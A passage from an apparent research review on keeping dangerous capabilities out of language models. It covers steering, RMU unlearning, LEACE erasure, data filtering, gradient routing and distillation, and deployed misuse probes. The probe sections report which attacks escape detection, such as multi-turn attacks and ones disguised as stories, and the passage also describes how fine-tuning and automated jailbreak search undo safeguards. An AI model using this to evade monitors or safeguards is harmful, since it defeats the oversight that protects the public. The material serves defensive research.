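| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Strong steering cut the Toxigen score from 49.5 to 2.6 in the model with 10 per cent toxic data, but only from 41.4 to 19.8 in the clean model. This comparison overstates the benefit of the toxic data, because strong steering also did more damage to the first model's predictions. A fairer comparison uses steering strengths that reduce the models' general ability by similar amounts. With weak steering, the model with toxic data scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, better on both measures than the clean model under strong steering (19.8 at 2.88). On Real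 Toxicity Prompts, however, most of the advantage disappears. Medium steering brought the model with toxic data to 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering brought the clean model to 13.3 at 2.88.

Steered toxicity was lowest with 10 per cent toxic data. It rose again at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's level.

The size of the benefit also depended on the training method. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, the Toxigen score was 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the model with 10 per cent toxic data. The gap was much larger after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with scores of 38.9 and 27.5. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the models comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the search succeeded on 46 per cent of 200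 requests with the clean model and 38.5 per cent with the model trained on toxic data. That difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

The experiment is the most direct evidence that a model's thorough knowledge of a concept can help to suppress it, but the models were very small by current standards. Toxicity is also mostly a disposition rather than knowledge. Adding text about pathogens to make a pathogen direction clearer would give the model knowledge it might otherwise lack. The benefit also lasts only while someone applies the steering. A user with the weights can leave it out, leaving a model that scores 49.5 instead of 41.4.

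### Scrambling activations with RMU

Steering changes activations while the model runs. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, trains a similar change into the weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method together with the benchmark of hazardous questions. It works as follows:

1. Copy the model. One copy stays frozen, and training will change the other.
2. Choose a random vector *u* of length 1 and keep it for the whole of training.
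3. Run the changing copy on texts from the forget set, and adjust its weights so that its activations at a chosen layer move towards *cu*, where *c* sets the size.
4. Run both copies on texts from the retain set, and adjust the changing copy so that its activations stay close to the frozen copy's.

Training therefore reduces the average of

‖*M*(*x*_f) − *cu*‖² + α ‖*M*(*x*_r) − *M*\*(*x*_r)‖²,

where *M* and *M*\* give the activations of the changing and frozen copies, *x*_f and *x*_r are forget and retain texts, and α sets how much weight the retain texts get. Only three layers change.

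CUT, an earlier form of the method, drew its target from the model's own knowledge. It compared the frozen copy's activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushed the changing copy along the difference. RMU's random vector contains no information about bioterrorism. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) shows that a related method works with a random vector as long as the vector stays the same. One fixed vector lowered the WMDP score from 54.4 to 26.5 per cent, close to guessing, but when the vector changed at every step, the updates cancelled one another and the model unlearned almost nothing. In Erasure of Language Memory, by contrast, the model kept most of its biology score when a random target replaced its own judgement.

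RMU gets its information about what to remove from the forget set. For biology, this set consisted of research papers that the benchmark's writers had used to compose their questions. For cybersecurity, it consisted of passages collected from the code-sharing site GitHub and filtered for relevance. Domain experts had written the 4,157 questions at a cost of more than 200,000 dollars. The choice of what to forget thus depended on human expertise, while the frozen copy was used mainly to determine what to keep. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that also uses the frozen copy's activations on the hazardous texts to set the size of the target.

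A model treated with RMU also depends on its own knowledge. It has to produce scrambled activations for hazardous text, such as hazardous biology, and normal ones for everything else, so it must still be able to tell the two apart.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2, while general knowledge fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. Linear probes trained on the treated model's activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. But the model also lost much of its introductory virology and computer security, though it kept its college biology and computer science. This happened because the retain set was general text from Wikipedia, which contained little to mark where the hazardous part of those subjects began. A retain set closer to the subject worked worse, since training on it restored some of the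 knowledge the model was supposed to lose.

*The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it unlearns it, since most layers never change. The next section covers the harder test of how well the effect survives retraining.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Unlike RMU, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) comes with a guarantee about what remains, though a narrow one. It takes a set of activations, each with a label such as "harmful" or "harmless", and changes them so that no linear classifier can predict the labels from them better than one that ignores them. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when both groups have the same average activation.

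A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. If both groups share an average activation, the classifier gives them the same average score. Training normally minimises a convex loss, which means the average loss over varied scores is at least as high as the loss at their average. A classifier that varies its scores therefore can't do better than one that always gives the same score.

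Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least:

*h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − μ),

where μ is the average of all the activations. The matrix *W* rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part in which the groups' averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. With only two groups, *P* picks out a single direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the activations already vary equally in every direction and average zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary projection above.

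One experiment used short biographies labelled by gender and profession. Erasing gender from the activations of BERT, an early language model, reduced the accuracy of linear predictions of gender to chance, while accuracy for profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

In another, the labels used to find what to erase came from a small program that tags each word as a noun, a verb and so on, but can't write sentences. Erasing this part-of-speech information at every layer raised the loss of Meta's LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69.

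The guarantee doesn't cover every way of reading activations. Suppose all harmless texts have a reading of 0 on some direction, while three quarters of the harmful ones have a reading of 1 and the rest −3. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would change nothing. Yet a randomly chosen harmful text has a higher reading than a harmless one 75 per cent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the groups' averages are equal.

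A larger gap is that non-linear classifiers may still detect an erased concept, and the later layers of a neural network are themselves non-linear. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless the person making the edit knows in detail how the data was generated. Erasing a concept from activations also differs from removing a capability, because the weights that compute the concept can remain unchanged.

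### Probes in deployed systems

Reading a direction does much less damage than removing it, and by 2026 several AI companies were using probes to watch for misuse. Anthropic uses them on Claude Mythos Preview to monitor three kinds of cyber activity. The first, which includes writing computer worms, is almost never legitimate. The second, which includes developing exploits, has some legitimate uses but could do great harm. The third, which includes finding vulnerabilities, is usually legitimate. Anthropic did not block these activities for the vetted partners who first received the model. In models for general release, it planned to block the first kind and, in many or most cases, the second. Its description of these probes gives no error rates.

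In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) developed probes to detect cyber attacks, and their findings guided the probes that Google added to the public versions of Gemini. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of the training prompts. The simplest design applies a linear probe to every token and averages the scores. The design the researchers selected takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and reports the highest result. They compared both designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to classify the same prompts.

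| Test prompts | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms (%)* | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| *Missed attacks (%)* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
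| Publicly known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks disguised as stories by a model | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The averaged probe missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still about −1. Using the score of the highest-scoring window instead solves this, but the selected probe still missed over two fifths of the attacks that a model had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. The test prompts were deliberately difficult and unlike the training data, so the error rates in ordinary use may be quite different.

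The newest published results are for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 weights that carries information forward from earlier tokens. It caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in long sessions of agent work and flagged 5.44 per cent of the harmless sessions in the same test. It raised false alarms in 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The probe did worse on single requests without a surrounding session, catching 78.7 per cent of harmful ones and flagging 5.73 per cent of harmless ones at the same setting.

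When misuse is rare, even a probe with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless sessions than harmful ones. Suppose one session in a thousand is harmful, and a probe catches 93 per cent of these and flags 0.56 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 sessions it would catch 93 harmful ones and raise about 560 false alarms. Developers therefore often use a probe to decide which cases need a closer look, as in the system Cunningham and colleagues describe. Kramár and colleagues found that using a probe and sending about 8 per cent of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors overall than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margin was uncertain.

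Building Beam's probe required a lot of capability. Alfano and colleagues had an automated attacker push models into carrying out harmful cyber tasks, and it succeeded against Beam on 84 of 100 objectives. A language model then divided the recorded sessions into passages and judged each one, producing over a million labels. The finished probe works without the attacker or the judge, but it still needs Beam's activations. Whether such a probe would work on a model trained without any attack data is a separate question, and the answer would help show how far a model's ability to recognize attacks depends on its ability to produce them.

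Alfano and colleagues tested the probe by replaying sessions in which an outside firm's automated attacker had tried to get past Beam's safeguards. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacker had also never faced the probe, so it had no chance to learn how to avoid it.

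## Keeping the knowledge out of the finished model

A model that never learned to attack software would have no internal direction for a monitoring probe to detect, and little need for monitoring. Developers can try to build such a model by filtering the target knowledge out of the training data. They can also confine that knowledge to weights that they later delete, or train a new network on the outputs of a model that no longer shows the capability. All of these methods still need some source of knowledge about the target to separate it from everything else, even though they appear to be counterexamples to the argument that suppressing a capability usually takes a model that has it.

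### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the open-model group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep language models from learning about biological weapons. They used the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous questions, as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Their filter had two stages:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, listed the key terms in 24,453 documents from WMDP's forget set. Software searched the training data for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the total.
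2. A small classifier judged the remaining documents. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 examples, including hazardous and ordinary biology texts that experts had labelled.

Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keywords flagged. No capable model took part in this filtering, but a model ten times the size of the ones they trained had written the keyword list, using papers that WMDP's experts had chosen.

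Such filters discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the biology classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Filtering caused no noticeable loss of general ability. To test knowledge of biology, they first dropped the WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Picking the longest option scored 46 per cent on the full set. When the filtered models had to rate each option without seeing the others, they did no better than chance.

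The filtered models also resisted retraining on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best existing safeguards lasted. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Still, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06 per cent of the original training data, so a determined attacker could obtain the computation for a longer attack. The researchers think collecting enough good data would be harder.

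The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was given to them. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about biological threats, each answered in the abstract of a published paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract because, although they lacked the facts, they could still read a technical passage and apply it. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection, but all the defences failed against an attack that used both fine-tuning and abstracts. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore regain much of what its training left out, although the researchers note that a person with the same tool could find the information without the model.

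The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had Claude rewrite the papers to be wrong and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit cues in the questions.

### Filtering out medicine

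A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents can miss a dangerous sentence in a harmless article. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, but it picked up some French because a few of those pages contained French phrases. For their experiment on medicine, they therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but training never rewarded it for predicting them. In the other, which they call removal, they also replaced each medical token with a meaningless placeholder.

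The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, measured how well each predicted medical text, and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. To match the largest model, an unfiltered one would need about a thirtieth of the computation after document filtering and less than a 7,000th after token removal. The researchers call these compute slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 times.

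The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less certain than it looks. In training of this kind, computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the smallest unfiltered model would have used about a 900th of the largest one's computation. The 7,000-fold figure lies outside that range and seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model. But other tests also show a large effect. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed.

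Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU. The model trained with the milder form of token filtering needed 3 times as many, and the one trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many. RMU's relative weakness grew with model size. Keeping medical knowledge out during training was therefore more durable than scrambling it afterwards, though the advantage was small for document filtering.

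None of the finished models needed to know medicine for this to work, but the models that built the filter did. The first of them was Gemma 2 9B, a Google model five times the size of the largest one they trained. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder had already broken Gemma's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond mainly to one topic. The filter came together as follows:

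1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which descriptions were medical. After dropping the poorly described features, Rathi and Radford had about 600 left.
3. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any medical activation, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
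4. They trained a probe to reproduce the labels from the activations of a much smaller language model, with 224 million weights, and used it to filter the full training data.

Even the small model in the last step had some medical knowledge, because half of its training text came from medical papers. This improved its labels slightly.

How much the labelling models need to know is a harder question. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the filter's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. They also had a model with only 13 million weights label tokens, and trained the larger model's probe to copy those labels. The probe became more accurate than the labels. A weak labeller may therefore be enough, at least for a subject with a vocabulary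 as distinctive as medicine's. However, the weak labeller had learned from the labels based on Gemma, so its training still depended on a model that knew medicine.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their labellers were far more capable than the models they trained. A leading developer has no labeller far more capable than its next model, but it may not need one if recognising a dangerous topic is much easier than mastering it. The next section examines that possibility and whether filtered models can still recognise and refuse medical questions.

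### Confining knowledge to weights that developers delete

Filtering fails wherever a dangerous passage gets past the filter. An alternative is to train the model on everything but control where in the network it stores what it learns. For each piece of training text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the prediction. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block part of the gradient when the text concerns the capability they want to remove, so that training on that text mainly changes a chosen part of the network. They delete that part after training.

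This can work even if many dangerous passages are unlabelled. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single activation in each of several layers. After training, that activation also favoured words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". They call this *absorption*. Once the chosen part of the network has learned something useful about a topic, it also helps to predict unlabelled text on that topic. This reduces the prediction errors on that text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

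Cloud and colleagues compared routing with filtering in a small model trained on children's stories. The target was any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. Routing removed the target better than filtering when some of these stories were unlabeled, but filtering was more resistant to retraining when all of them were labeled. Routing also made the model worse at other stories.

The largest test used a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words related to virology, including "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen part of the model damaged its predictions of ordinary web pages slightly more than its predictions of hazardous biology papers. Brief training then repaired most of the general damage, and further training on two of the biology papers tested whether the target capability could be restored. After both steps, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on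 the biology papers but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The method had therefore removed something specific to the target, though not much.

Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version called selective gradient masking:

1. Reserve a small part of the network for the target. In their largest model this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer.
2. On text labelled as the target, change only the reserved weights.
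3. On text labelled as harmless, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. On unlabelled text, train the whole network as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and used masking to try to remove biology, relying on topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than either of the others. Masking slowed training by about 5 or 6 per cent.

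In a relearning test, a model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model trained with the narrower filter needed 85 million, and the masked model and the one trained with the broader filter each needed 92 million. Part of the masked model's resistance may come from its weaker general knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with an equally weak model trained with the narrower filter, the two recovered at the same rate in the later stages.

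A separate experiment on Spanish measured how much the rest of the network learns from unlabelled text. The model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the deletion it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent as many. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Leakage into the rest of the network shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. All these models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues could not test them on dangerous capabilities.

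Masking depends on a capable model more directly than filtering does, because the model has the target capability until the reserved weights are removed in the last step. The model's growing knowledge also helps sort the training text, since unlabelled biology text mostly changes the reserved weights because they have already learned some biology. Shilov and colleagues regard the capable version as a benefit, since a developer could keep it for trusted users such as medical researchers and give everyone else the version without the reserved weights.

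### Training a new network on a suppressed model's outputs

Developers can't filter what an existing model has already learned, but they can train another model on its outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) begin by showing why changing the original model's outputs isn't enough. They trained a small model that knew English and Korean to imitate a reference model that had never seen Korean. It did so almost perfectly, but with a little Korean training it recovered the language much faster than the reference model could learn it. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same reference model learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the skills to be removed were multiplication and division.

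Distillation trains one model to imitate another model's outputs. Since developers rarely have a perfect reference model, Lee and colleagues tried using a model with the unwanted capability suppressed as the teacher. One way they suppressed Korean was to train the original model to spread its guesses evenly over all possible tokens when it read Korean text. A new network trained on this teacher's outputs learned its English but not the Korean that remained hidden in the teacher's weights.

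Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so their method UNDO starts from a damaged copy of the teacher instead. If θ is the list of the suppressed model's weights and *N* is a list of random numbers, the copy starts with

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where α sets how much of the original to discard and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 paired with a random number of 0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.218. The damaged copy then learns from the teacher's outputs until it has regained at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retained tasks, or has gone through the training data once.

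Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The saving in computation assumes that the developer already has a capable model. If the developer had to train one first, UNDO would take more computation than filtering.

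UNDO can work with so few labels because the teacher already treats the two languages differently. The text used for distillation includes unlabelled Korean. The teacher predicts English well but gives uninformative predictions on Korean, so it has to distinguish the two. The teacher is therefore a source model that still has the target capability in suppressed form, but developers can delete the teacher once the new model is ready. The teacher's quality also affects how resistant the student is. In arithmetic, a teacher made with RMU had lost more of the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep than the best teacher had, and its student was less resistant.

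The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied a milder form of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on the WMDP questions. It slowed relearning, but general knowledge fell by about 5 per cent, and some other methods achieved a similar balance. They suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as its original training. That is plausible, but they did not test longer training.

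### Whether prevention weakens as models improve

A more capable model might infer what its developers left out of its training data. Wu (2021), in *Filtering vs finetuning*, predicted that filtering would become less effective as models got better at generalising. In Wu's example, a user asks a model trained without racist documents to write an essay defending a racist claim. A model that understands essays and arguments well enough could write one anyway. Wu expected fine-tuning to become more effective, because better models would need fewer examples to understand which values their developers wanted.

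The example concerns a disposition more than knowledge, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works much better against precise knowledge. But the same worry can apply to knowledge. Cloud and colleagues argue that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Filtering out only material about weapons might leave enough for a model to infer the rest, and filtering broadly enough to prevent this would make the model useless for biology.

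Wu's prediction could still come true for much larger models, although Rathi and Radford's results seem to point the other way. They found that both document and token filtering caused a larger slowdown in larger models, but their measure compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one. Suppose a developer uses 100 times more computation and the slowdown becomes 10 times larger. The new filtered model will then be as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 10 times more computation than the one the old filtered model matched. Filtering has become more effective by Rathi and Radford's measure, but the filtered model knows more medicine than before. This is roughly what happened in their experiments, where filtered models kept improving on medical text as they grew, only more slowly than unfiltered ones.

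Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few examples that filters miss, or from material they find with a search tool. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful examples in training data. That research found that the number of examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, which suggests that larger models need more accurate filters. The comparison is imperfect because attackers design planted examples to have an effect, while a stray paragraph about a virus may teach a model very little.

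Whether knowledge can be kept out of a model depends largely on whether the model can infer it from the information that remains. It usually can't infer isolated facts, such as drug interactions. But a model that understands code well can find a flaw in a program, because the program itself contains the necessary information.

### Cyber ability in Anthropic's models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said it had experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber capabilities. Its announcement didn't describe the method or how well it worked. For the next two versions, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training on cyber tasks, according to its release notes as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

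Opus 5, released in July 2026, nevertheless became much better at such tasks. Anthropic attributes this to general improvements in capability. Its system card compares Opus 5 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, its stronger model for cyber tasks, in tests with the safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw (%) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 |
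| Complete exploits in the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, out of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them (turning them into working attacks). It still produced six times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test and about fifty times as many in the Chrome test, so avoiding cyber training had not kept its ability to exploit flaws low.

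The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may be partly due to the training that Anthropic left out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports record scores for Opus 5 on tests of coding and office work, so the model did not lag behind in everything. But the two models differ in other ways, and measuring the effect of the omission would require a version of Opus 5 with cyber training. The gap also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks and completed one such attack in 8 of 10 attempts. These networks contain weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so attacking them takes somewhat different skills from writing a browser exploit.

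Leaving out cyber exercises is a much weaker measure than the filters that removed biology or medicine, since Opus 5 still had extensive training in programming. To limit misuse, Anthropic relies on suppression, using a probe and a classifier to block exploit development. It lets all users search source code for flaws, because programmers need to find flaws to fix them.

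## Recognising something without being able to do it

The classifier that guards Opus 5 has to recognise exploits to block their development, but it may not need to be able to write them. The argument that suppression usually relies on a capable model assumes that models can usually produce what they can recognise. If models can often recognise dangerous outputs without being able to produce them, developers could suppress a dangerous capability with a recogniser that is itself harmless.

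### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Someone looking for the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 could try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 135-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which a computer completes almost instantly. Recovering two primes of that size from their product is a large computing project. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September 2026, by coordinating computing capacity rather than discovering a new algorithm.

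RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this difference because anyone who could factor a user's public number could work out the secret key. AI agents at Google DeepMind have made old 1,024-bit keys (about 309 digits) cheaper to attack, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). Claims on social media in late November 2026 that AI had broken RSA were false, according to Martin (*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026). No published method lets an ordinary computer factor a 2,048-bit key, though a very short program can check the factors.

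Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, separates the two abilities even more sharply. A proof in Lean is a series of steps in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, but it has no method for discovering proofs.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast methods can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method quickly finds a fairly good split. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even a slightly better one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

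Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Lean had verified a proof it could not have found.

### What makes checking easy

Factoring and Lean both rely on a precise standard and a certificate. The standard defines a right answer. In factoring, for example, two numbers must multiply to give a third. The certificate is an answer that contains everything a simple checker needs to test it against the standard.

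People still have to supply the statement that Lean checks a proof against. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician must confirm that this formal statement matches the problem people wanted to solve. If the statement is slightly too weak, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong thing. Results are also much harder to judge without a proof that Lean can check. OpenAI released hundreds of results with the Unique Games proof, and not all of them had Lean versions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of these results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

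There is usually no precise standard or certificate for deciding whether a text is harmful. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) note in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that some definitions of toxicity focus on hate speech and others on stereotypes or social bias. They used Perspective, a popular toxicity classifier, but acknowledge that it flags some neutral text and reflects the values of the people who labelled its training data.

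*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1-8B misjudged an article about motorised sunglasses. The article opened with a joke that the Earth would soon end in a ball of fire, and that a glowing ball outside was sending radiation at everyone. The model scored it 4 for danger on a scale from 0 to 5, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

Harmful text rarely contains proof that it would do harm. A recipe for a nerve agent doesn't show that the recipe works, so a judge needs knowledge of chemistry or a laboratory to check it. A judge with neither may be able to tell that the text is about nerve agents but not whether it is dangerous.

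Someone who can't write exploits can still recognise a working one by running it on an isolated computer and checking whether it reads a file that should be out of reach. But this test needs a finished exploit, so it can't help a chatbot decide whether to answer a request. It also can't show whether the person running the exploit is a criminal or the owner of the computer.

A reliable checker can also help someone train a model to do the task being checked. Reinforcement learning can reward a model whenever an attempt passes the check, so a model that succeeds occasionally may learn to succeed often. Perez and colleagues used a classifier this way to train a model to provoke offensive replies. The method doesn't help a model guess the factors of a 2,048-bit key, because there are more than 2^1,000 primes of the right size and a guess would practically never pass. A checker for a dangerous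 task is therefore riskier if someone also has a model that can already do the task sometimes.

### Producing without being able to judge

Some models may be better at producing work than at judging it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, whereas people usually find generating harder. It described two ways to test this. In a selective test, a model picks the right answer from a list for a task it could also answer in its own words. In an interrogative test, a model answers questions about something it has just produced. The hypothesis is that models do worse on these tests than people who produce work of similar quality.

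The hypothesis dates from 2023, and newer models may not show the same gap. It fits evidence from that period. For example, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved most school mathematics problems but got fewer right after reviewing its answers.

By Bayes' rule, the probabilities a model uses to write text also contain information for classifying it. But when a developer uses a capable model as a judge by asking it in words whether a text is harmful, its reply may not make good use of that information. Keeping a model that can produce the target text therefore doesn't guarantee a good recogniser.

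### Toxic text

If recognising a target didn't depend on the knowledge used to produce it, removing the target from a model's training data wouldn't make the model worse at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues tested this with toxic text, using models with 1.5 billion weights. They used Perspective to score the toxicity of every document in a large collection of web pages from 0 to 1, removed the documents above a chosen score, and trained a model on the rest. Their strictest threshold, 0.3, left 61 per cent of the text.

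They then fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, so any systematic difference in how well the models identified toxicity had to come from pretraining. Heavier filtering made models write less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. On every test, a model trained with an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents, identified toxicity best.

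The smaller amount of training text can't be the whole explanation, because the models got better at identifying toxicity when a different filter removed more than half of the text for poor quality. Less text might still have made the models weaker in general, since the strictest filter lowered their scores on unrelated questions by 2.7 per cent on average.

That quality filter also made models write more toxic text, so the two abilities again changed together. But when Longpre and colleagues left Wikipedia out of another collection, toxic output rose noticeably while identification hardly changed. Training data can evidently affect how readily a model writes toxic text without much affecting how well it recognises such text.

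Maini and colleagues instead measured how often models complied with harmful requests. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then taught each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which attacks hardly ever succeeded. Finally, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and attacked them again.

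| Pretraining data | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8 |
| The same, plus mildly harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6 |
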